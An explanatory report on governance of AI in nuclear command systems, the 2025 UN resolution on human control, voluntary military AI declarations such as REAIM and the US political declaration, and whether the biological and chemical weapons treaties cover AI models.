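No binding international rule expressly requires a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India have all said that people should or will make that decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that went further, demanding human control over the whole system that informs the decision and carries it out. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

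### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to run its nuclear forces. AI could have a role in each of its main functions.

| Function | What it involves | Possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites and radars look for missile launches, and officers judge whether an alert is real | Separating launches from false signals; predicting targets and damage |
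| Advice to leaders | Staff assess the situation and present options, mostly from plans they prepared in advance | Combining intelligence; comparing options; planning retaliation |
| Transmission of orders | Officers authenticate an order and send it to crews in silos, submarines and bombers | Rerouting messages around damaged links; detecting forged messages |

Governments rarely disclose what AI they have installed, so most of the evidence comes from what officials and military experts write. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. The comparison shows American, Chinese and Russian interest in AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. Russian sources describe AI as already supporting day-to-day decisions and as useful for planning retaliation.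 Chinese experts have also warned against trusting it too much.

The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps interpret large streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The remark does not show that AI helps advise the president on nuclear use, though AI may already process some of the information that such advice would rely on.

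### A human decision and human control

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, but his job was to check the information on which others might have acted. A promise that humans will make the final decision would still allow a state to replace him with software.

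The leader would still make the decision, but if software has filtered the alarm, estimated the damage and ranked the options, the leader may be approving a conclusion that no person has examined. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that automation bias is a danger here too, because a model's recommendations can look more objective than human ones.

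A radar may process thousands of signals a second, so a person cannot approve every output of every AI component. Human control of each component would have to mean something like testing it, understanding its limits, monitoring it and being able to overrule it. Each of these is harder for nuclear warning than for most uses of AI.

Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 signals a day and wrongly labels one in a million as a missile launch. It would produce a false alarm about once every three years. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that, engineers would need about three million realistic tests without a false alarm, equivalent to more than eight years of operation. They could measure how often the system would miss an attack only through simulation, because no state has recorded a real nuclear missile attack. RSIS adds that an enemy could poison the training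 data so that a system ignores particular threats, and that people might not notice before a crisis.

AI's effect on the time available for a decision is harder to predict. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If officers need eight minutes to confirm an attack and software cuts this to three, the president gains five minutes to think, call Moscow or wait for better information. But if commanders expect the enemy to act faster too, they may use those minutes to prepare an earlier launch. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto accepts that AI could identify threats more accurately but fears that its speed will leave less time to deliberate. The effect depends largely on whether governments change their launch procedures when they change their software.

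### What the nuclear powers have promised

In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Both countries and France then made a joint commitment in a paper for that year's conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

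The three governments again promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use at the UN in October 2025, according to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). The word "informing" extends the promise to steps before the final order, so it would plausibly cover an officer in Petrov's position. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and none has published a list.

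Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a significant step for China, which Washington had publicly urged that spring to match the Western commitment. The agreement is narrower than that commitment because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. The two leaders signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance. The next section covers the November 2026 talks on military AI between Presidents Trump and Xi.

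India told the First Committee in November 2025 that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine assigns the decision to its president. This implies a human decision but leaves open what part AI may play. By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an "automatic" and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system for those forces. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow standing orders, but the law does not guarantee that a human would make a new decision at the time.

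### What Resolution 80/23 demands

Mexico led the drafting of the first General Assembly resolution on this subject, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its initial co-sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025.

The first operative paragraph, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It applies to all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it also covers older kinds of automation. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system, designed to help launch a counter-strike if an attack cut off the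 leadership, combined preset conditions with a small human crew. A system like this falls under the demand even without AI.

The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies that put the principle into practice. Under those policies, command systems that use AI would remain under human control and could not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. A sentence in a strategy document could affirm this, but implementing it would require more detail, such as a rule that officers must confirm an alert with two different kinds of sensor before it reaches the leadership.

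The remaining requests are for common understandings and confidence-building measures within existing disarmament bodies, and for further discussion at the Assembly's 2026 session. "Demands" is an unusually strong verb for an Assembly resolution, but it is no more legally binding than "encourages".

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. RSIS lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. The resolution received about fifty fewer votes than the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general, which the Assembly adopted the same day. Part of the difference came from countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, such as Japan, which abstained.

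### Why states that promise human decisions refused the text

France explained the three Western votes against the draft in a joint statement after the First Committee approved it. The only specific complaint was that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. France then restated the three governments' commitment to human control.

The complaint has some substance. AI that interprets sensor data better than older software could reduce false alarms and so make an accidental launch less likely. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, agreed that the text could have better shown how AI might help prevent nuclear war. But the demand for human control does not forbid these uses, since it is expressly written for command systems that contain AI. Other governments with similar reservations abstained. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*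 (2025), an automatic transcript, Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India said that AI could improve command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

The difference between the Western promise and the resolution probably explains more. Under their promise, the three governments choose which actions need human control and how much to disclose. The resolution extends control and oversight to the whole system and asks for published policies, which other states could then cite against them. RSIS infers that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, even in a non-binding text. France's statement offers some support, because in it the three governments also reject any argument that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary law. They evidently consider how others might use UN texts against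 them later.

RSIS also summarises the objections of three other nuclear-armed states. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. China's reasons resembled the Western ones. Pakistan thought the text was too narrow because AI can create nuclear risks outside command systems. It also said the text overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose.

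Pakistan's point about disclosure has some merit, because a state with a small arsenal may fear that publishing details of its command system would help an enemy disable it. Sponsors could answer that a government can state a rule for human checks without revealing the location of its bunkers or the software it uses.

The vagueness of the resolution's central terms is also a serious problem. India said that states lack a common understanding of some of the concepts, and Switzerland criticised the text for neglecting what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. If one government thinks "oversight" means an officer watching a screen and another thinks it means the power to stop a process, both could claim to comply. Switzerland still voted yes and asked for more detailed follow-up, which suggests that states could object to the vagueness without voting against the resolution.

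Mexico had already weakened the draft to attract support. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had given up much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back". Zimbabwe, perhaps the clearest on what the supporters wanted, said that AI should never be in a position to make launch decisions, and stressed that its vote did not license nuclear use by humans. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), an editorial for a disarmament group, calls the resolution an important step and the nuclear powers' votes a sign of "grave danger". None of the nine nuclear powers accepted this form of international scrutiny, but the votes alone do not show that any of them plans to automate a launch.

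### The failed review conference and the follow-up in 2026

The NPT was the obvious place to continue the discussion because it legally obliges its parties, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Its parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it and failed to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row. According to El Universal's *México lamenta falta de acuerdos en Conferencia sobre armas nucleares*, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the heavily revised draft forward for adoption.

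AI does not appear to have caused the conference's failure to agree on a text, and one of the passages still in dispute concerned Iran. But Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The conference therefore produced none of the common understandings that the Assembly had requested five months earlier. Even an agreed text would not have covered India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

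Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026. On 3 November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that his country was still promoting its initiative. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans must always be involved in decisions to use weapons of mass destruction. His description extends the idea to biological and chemical weapons but concerns the decision to use the weapons, the part that several nuclear powers already accept. The article gives no details of a new text or vote.

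On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which have renounced nuclear weapons, made a firmer appeal at the treaty's first review conference. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks of nuclear weapons and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

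### What binds, what is promised and what is urged

| Text | Whom it concerns | What it requires or seeks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | All states | Limits on any nuclear attack, with no express rule on who launches it | Binding |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 75 parties, none nuclear-armed | No possession, threat or use | Binding on parties |
| Joint Western commitment | France, United Kingdom, United States | Human control of actions critical to the decision | Promised |
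| Biden–Xi statement | China, United States | Human control of the decision | Promised |
| India's 2025 position | India | Decisions by humans | Stated policy |
| Resolution 80/23 | Nuclear-armed states | Human control of the whole command system | Urged |
| 2026 declaration of the prohibition treaty's parties | Nuclear-armed states | Human control | Urged |

The law of war comes closest to a general duty for humans to decide. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that their use would generally violate that law, though it could not say definitively whether this held for a state in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The argument that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful therefore applies to nuclear weapons too, but it has less support in treaty text than it does for conventional weapons. The United Kingdom and France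 joined Additional Protocol I on the understanding that its new rules do not regulate nuclear weapons, and the United States never joined. Customary rules still bind all three, but they do not specify who must give a launch order.

The NPT does not require humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It forbids nuclear powers to transfer control of their weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but the drafters were thinking of other states, alliances and armed groups, and software that a state runs itself is hardly a recipient in the ordinary sense. If faulty software launched a missile, the state would still be responsible, because the system belongs to its armed forces. This gives governments a reason to keep control but does not oblige them to do so in any particular way.

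Several nuclear powers have made similar promises, but these do not meet the test for customary law explained in the previous section, because the states present human control as policy, not as existing law. Their actual practice is also secret. A vote in which every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained adds little evidence of a customary rule. The five of them with a veto would probably be no more willing to accept a binding Security Council decision.

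Domestic law can bind a government where international law does not. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A later Congress can change that policy. The American commitment to human control has so far survived a change of government. The Trump administration repeated it in October 2025, in the same weeks that it reversed the American vote on military AI.

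## What do voluntary declarations on military AI add?

Voluntary declarations mainly add practical detail on how armies should test AI systems, train operators and keep records, which treaties barely address. They add few limits on what armies may do with AI. Governments have endorsed five main texts since 2023, but neither China nor the United States supports the latest.

### The American declaration

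The United States launched its declaration in February 2023, at the first international summit on military AI in The Hague, and issued a revised version that November. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Defense Department news article, counted 47 endorsing states. According to the South China Morning Post, they included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

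The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. People who use or approve a system should understand its limits well enough to avoid automation bias. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and armed forces should test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features still work. They should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The remaining measures cover adoption of the principles by armed forces, legal review, bias, appropriate care and auditable design.

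The measures use "should", but the endorsing states also declare that they "will" implement them and release appropriate information about how they do so. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that the text is not legally binding and does not alter existing obligations, and that the measures apply to decision-support and back-office systems as well as weapons. The declaration therefore covers Maven, which would probably not need a weapons review under US rules.

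The February version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*), but the final version does not. The United States had already promised this in its 2022 nuclear strategy, so the omission did not release it from that promise.

### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea founded, bring companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. The first, in The Hague, produced a short "Call to Action". IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reports that the signatories promised to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations.

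The 2024 summit in Seoul adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that, according to Fortune (2024), called for human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. More than 60 states, including the United States, endorsed it, but China did not.

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, tried to turn these principles into practice. Its 28-paragraph "Pathways to Action" invites governments and others to test systems for defined uses, review their legality and assess their risks before deployment. Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the appropriate level of human involvement depends on factors such as the setting, the system's task and the operator's fatigue. States should keep audit trails and report incidents. They could also appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer, share their methods of legal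 review, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. One paragraph warns that AI may advance faster than methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence.

About a third of the countries present endorsed the A Coruña Declaration on the day, according to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Foreign Ministry later listed 45 endorsers in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Ukraine and three nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom). China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are not on the list.

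### What the Global Commission recommended

The first summit also set up an independent Global Commission, which published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) summarises the report's three guiding principles: international law applies to military AI, states should design and test systems methodically throughout the systems' life cycle, and the people involved should be able to make informed decisions.

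The commission made five core recommendations:

- base military AI on ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life
- conclude a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise nuclear use
- establish a permanent dialogue between states
- build a central network of experts to spread knowledge and skills

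The A Coruña text takes up only the first two. RSIS thinks that nuclear-armed states resisted the third because they want no conditions on how they deploy their weapons, and that states were wary of the cost of new institutions. The first explanation is plausible for a binding agreement, but it does not explain why the summit also dropped Seoul's voluntary commitment on nuclear weapons, since France and the United Kingdom had made much the same promise in 2022.

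The idea of a regular dialogue has had more success at the UN, where the Dutch and South Korean resolution of October 2026 provides for a "structured dialogue".

### The Paris Declaration

France promoted a narrower text at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The text's central pledge, according to France's submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report (*Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*), is that endorsers will not authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

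This pledge is the firmest promise about weapons in any of the five texts, but it covers very little. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley has chosen the area, the time and the kind of target, so a government could easily deny that the drone is completely outside human control. The pledge would more clearly exclude a weapon that started attacks without a commander ordering its use, but few armies would want such a weapon.

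Twenty-six of about 60 countries endorsed the text at the summit, and France later counted 28. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that the United States and the United Kingdom signed none of the summit's three statements.

### Which measures go beyond existing law?

The American and A Coruña texts are the most detailed, so they are the easiest to compare with the law.

| Measure | American declaration | A Coruña text | Compared with existing law |
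|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the law of war | Yes | Yes | Restates it |
| Keep people responsible for decisions | Yes, through the chain of command | Yes | Restates it |
| Review legality | Yes | Yes | Restates Article 36 for parties to Additional Protocol I; disputed for others |
| Keep human judgement in decision support | Through training against automation bias | Yes | Partly new; the law requires planners to verify targets |
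| Train operators in the system's limits | Yes | Yes | Partly new; the law expressly requires only legal instruction |
| Be able to deactivate a faulty system | Yes | No | Partly new; the law requires commanders to cancel unlawful attacks |
| Test throughout the system's life | Yes | Yes | Mostly new |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Yes | No; suggests a national focal point | New |
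| Audit trails or auditable design | Yes | Yes | New |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | New |
| Share information with other states or the public | Yes, where "appropriate" | Yes, voluntarily | New |

Testing for defined uses may be the most valuable addition. When an army moves its scanning software to an area with far fewer combatants, Article 36 may not require a new review, because the software is unchanged. An army that follows the American declaration would have to decide whether the new area falls within the use it defined and tested, and run new tests if it does not.

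The declarations still leave each government to make the most difficult choice, which is how much error and how little human checking to accept. None of them sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for a human check, so an army could document that most of its software's flags are wrong and keep using the software. Any limit would then have to come from the law of war.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

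China and the United States have also discussed military AI directly. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the two governments also decided to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

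The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

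The second version is much narrower. It would let an admiral in a war like the one in Iran order an operation and leave software to choose every target, because a human would still have been involved in the launch. The first version would require a human to take part in each targeting decision. Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which could rule out the admiral's plan if choosing the targets counts as part of the action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has said what counts as "major" or how anyone would monitor the understanding.

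There is also little evidence of what China accepted. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a general aim, and the quoted passage does not mention armed forces.

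An oral agreement can bind states under international law, but only if they meant it to, and neither government has suggested that they did. The understanding is best read as a political commitment that one side has described. It covers more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but its terms are less certain.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to write down such limits.

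### Have the declarations changed any army's doctrine?

No endorsing government appears to have publicly credited a change in its military doctrine to one of these declarations. Often, existing national policy seems to have shaped the declarations instead. The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, required explicit, well-defined uses, auditable methods and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Three years later, the United States put nearly the same wording into its declaration, so it had little to change in its own policy.

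Something similar may have happened with France and the A Coruña text. In its 2025 submission, France wrote that armies should tie AI systems to defined uses for which they have tested and validated them, under requirements proportionate to the benefits and risks. It also called for a training phase before operational use and for protecting the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data. The A Coruña text contains all of these points, some in almost identical words. France described its own practice in detail but did not attribute any of it to a declaration.

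Voluntary declarations can still help a state with no policy on military AI borrow from states that have one, and help allies agree on common tests. The best evidence of a declaration's influence would be a government that had no such policy, endorsed the declaration and then adopted its measures. But armies keep much of their doctrine secret, so outsiders may not see some changes.

The American record since 2023 is less encouraging. Under the declaration, states should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, yet the Pentagon has abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch. Endorsers also promise "appropriate information" about implementation, but the full inquiry into the Minab school strike remains unpublished. A government can do all this without formally withdrawing, and other endorsers have no legal claim against it.

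### Speed and detail against reach

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that such texts can do what treaty talks cannot. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that the American declaration is neither a treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation, but calls it "a blueprint for a growing consensus". It notes that the endorsers ranged from Britain and Japan to Libya and the Dominican Republic.

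Voluntary declarations have the advantage of speed. The United States gathered 47 endorsements within nine months of launching its declaration, whereas CCW parties needed twelve years to agree on even a working characterisation of autonomous weapons. Governments also accepted more practical detail than the UN resolutions contain, probably because they knew no court could enforce it.

The claim that voluntary texts reach the major powers was stronger in 2023 than it is now:

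| Text | Date | Endorsers | Position of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | China and the United States endorsed it |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 47 | The United States led it; China stayed out |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | The United States endorsed it; China stayed out |
| Paris Declaration | February 2025 | 26, later 28 | France led it; the United States and the United Kingdom stayed out |
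| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | France and the United Kingdom endorsed it; China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States stayed out |

Some of the decline has little to do with AI. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The list of endorsers fits this account. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection, co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI in 2025 but are not on Spain's list.

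A text's content probably affects its support too. The latest Dutch and South Korean resolution won nearly four times as many votes in the First Committee as the A Coruña text has endorsers. Voting for more discussion is easier for a government than promising audit trails and incident reports. Organisers may therefore have to choose between a detailed text and a widely supported one.

Critics also say that so many separate texts fragment the field and, as Bruun and colleagues note, could undermine more inclusive efforts at the UN. France, which had launched the Paris Declaration only months earlier, warned in its submission that parallel talks on terminology, principles and measures could produce competing or even contradictory results.

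So far the texts rarely contradict one another and differ mainly in what they leave out, so a government can choose the promises it finds easiest. The United Kingdom, for example, endorsed the American and A Coruña texts but not the Paris pledge on autonomous weapons. RSIS disputes that the UN process drew support away from REAIM, because the same two countries sponsor both and use the UN to bring the summits' ideas to more states.

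Stop Killer Robots objects more fundamentally that voluntary principles are the wrong tool. It wants the systems that REAIM discusses to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons and says that "we need legal safeguards now". Its argument is strongest for limits on targeting people, because a government under military pressure could abandon voluntary ones overnight. It is weaker for testing methods, which change quickly and would be hard to keep current in a treaty.

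The United States has stepped back from the UN as well as REAIM. In October 2026 it said that the UN was not the right place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik, a Senegalese news site. The next REAIM summit will take place in Nairobi in April 2027, according to the same article. In February, RSIS had doubted there would be a fourth summit and suggested that any future one should work on implementation instead of another outcome document. The endorsers of the American declaration could start by publishing the implementation information they promised in 2023.

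## Do the bans on biological and chemical weapons cover AI?

Governments' voluntary promises on military AI are not legally binding, but treaties prohibit almost every government from having biological or chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has more than 180 parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has 193. Neither treaty mentions AI. Both prohibit states from developing these weapons with any tool, including an AI model, but neither clearly treats the model itself as a weapon. States have not settled how far they must control private companies whose models could help a criminal make such weapons.

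### Banning by purpose

Article I of the BWC bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease or protecting people. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

Lawyers call this technique the general purpose criterion, because it bans an item by its purpose instead of by a fixed list. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government that grew tonnes of them could not justify that quantity as vaccine testing. The ban also covers agents that nobody had discovered or invented when the treaty entered into force in 1975.

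The parties have confirmed this at their review conferences, which they hold about every five years. UNODA's *Science and technology* records that the 2016 conference confirmed that Article I covers "all scientific and technological developments" in biology and any other relevant field. The conference also declared that the article covers natural and artificial agents, however they are produced. UNODA lists such statements as "additional understandings and agreements". The 2016 statement is definite enough to count as an agreed interpretation of the treaty. An earlier conference also went beyond the treaty's wording. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, but a 2011 text from the Seventh BWC Review Conference describes their use as "effectively a violation" of it.

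The understanding about new science means that the ban covers agents made in new ways, but it does not make every new scientific tool an agent.

### Is a model, or what it produces, a weapon?

AI can already design complete viruses. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon* summarises an experiment in which Samuel King and colleagues trained models on millions of natural genomes and used them to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural bacteriophage, which could be useful in medicine. The 16 viruses are biological agents under Article I, but they are lawful because their purpose is peaceful.

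A design that exists only as a computer file is harder to classify, because a file cannot infect anyone. The 2016 understanding covers the "components" of agents, which plausibly include a laboratory-made strand of DNA but probably not a text file describing one. The model weights that produced the file are even less likely to count.

A design model does not fit the treaty's wording on equipment either. Article I covers equipment designed to *use* an agent, so software that controls a device that releases one would plausibly count, at least as part of the device. The article does not mention equipment for making agents, probably because the same equipment also makes vaccines.

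Some experts read the article more broadly. In a background note in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the analyst Richard Guthrie says the criterion prohibits everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. On that view, a state would break the treaty simply by keeping a model for weapons work. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a biosecurity competition, counts the criterion among the treaty's strengths but argues that AI and other technologies are outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum".

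Guthrie's version fits the treaty's aims better than its wording, because Article I applies the test only to agents and toxins. The article's ban on development still covers most of the difference, since a state that uses a model to design an agent for an attack is developing a weapon, whether or not the model is one. The earliest stage is open to some argument because Article I does not mention research. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at making such weapons, but the final text left this out, so a government could describe an early computer study as mere research. That excuse weakens as the work approaches a specific agent with no peaceful use, since otherwise a state could finish everything except the last laboratory step and still claim to comply.

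The general purpose criterion is also harder to apply to software. The type and quantity of a pathogen or chemical are physical clues to its purpose, so an inspector who found tonnes of a pathogen could infer that it was meant for weapons. The number of copies of a model gives no such clue, because one copy can serve a thousand researchers. Evidence of purpose would have to come from what people asked the model to do, who employed them and what they did with the answers.

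### Helping others to make weapons

Article III prohibits states from transferring the items in Article I "to any recipient whatsoever". It also prohibits them from "in any way" assisting, encouraging or inducing others to make or acquire those items, but here the text names only states, groups of states and international organisations.

A government that gives another state's weapons laboratory access to a model, knowing what the laboratory does, is providing assistance, since "in any way" is broad enough to include software. The wording on assistance would not apply to giving a terrorist group the same access, and the wording on transfers would apply only if the model were itself an Article I item. The review conferences have narrowed this gap by declaring that Article III covers recipients at every level, including those within a country. Resolution 1540, discussed in the next section,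 deals with terrorists directly.

Article III does not specify what a supplier must know. It seems it must require some knowledge, because otherwise a state that exported microscopes would break the treaty whenever a buyer misused one. The general rule on helping another state commit a wrongful act applies only if the helping state knows the circumstances of that act. A government that supplies a model despite credible intelligence about the buyer's weapons programme is hard to distinguish from one that knows. If a government lets the whole world use a model, it may be aware that someone may misuse it, but it does not know of any particular wrongful act.

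The BWC Working Group, which the parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, notes in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) that three review conferences have called for "effective national export controls". Under these, states should authorise relevant transfers "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited". An official can apply that test to a sale or a licence by asking who the buyer is, but not to a public download, where nobody knows the recipients or their intentions.

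### "Prohibit and prevent"

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention deals most directly with private developers. Each state party must take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of the items in Article I. This duty applies on the state's territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, so it covers the activities of companies, universities and individuals there.

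Prohibiting requires a law with penalties. In the United States, for example, anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Preventing must require something more, since the treaty lists it separately. In 2011 the parties called for criminal laws and also for measures to keep agents secure in laboratories and during transport. A laboratory that stores a pathogen for vaccine research has no hostile purpose, but it locks the freezer to keep out people who might. Someone who believes that AI developers need safeguards can make the same argument for securing model weights.

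The International Court of Justice examined a similar duty in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The Court applied a due diligence standard and held that the duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. This is less than the knowledge required for complicity in genocide. But a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The Court added that the content of such duties varies from treaty to treaty, so the judgment is only a guide to the BWC. By analogy, a government that ignored a serious risk from a model could be in breach if someone then used the model to develop a weapon. A government that never passed the required criminal law would be in breach even if no one developed a weapon.

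Article IV also applies only to weapons developed in places the state governs. If a company releases a model in one country and a criminal uses it to make a weapon in another, the criminal's country has the clearest duty to prevent this. The company's home state can argue that nobody developed a weapon on its territory.

### The right to peaceful exchange

Article X gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. They must also implement the treaty in a way that avoids hampering each other's economic and technological development. A model that helps design vaccines has a peaceful use, so a developing country could argue that refusing to share it breaches this article.

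The supplier would answer that "fullest possible" leaves room for security and that Article III sometimes requires a refusal. No court or agency has settled how to balance the two articles. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues note that each party still interprets Article X's scope and the standard for complying with it for itself. The review conferences have supported both sides by calling for export controls and by warning that states should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers.

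According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, transfer controls were still among the most contested issues in August 2026. Some states wanted easier access to materials, technology and expertise, while others wanted to keep their sovereign power to refuse transfers. Barring whole countries from using an AI model is much harder to reconcile with Article X than having the model refuse dangerous requests from everyone, which restricts peaceful exchange very little.

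### The chemical weapons ban reaches further

The CWC, in force since 1997, also has a ban that depends on purpose. A toxic chemical, or a precursor for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

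The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban extends beyond its lists of chemicals, known as schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to routine inspection. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a chemical weapon even though the parties did not add its family of agents to the schedules until 2019. The ban would likewise cover a new, unlisted poison that AI designs and someone makes for an attack, though inspectors would have less reason to look for it.

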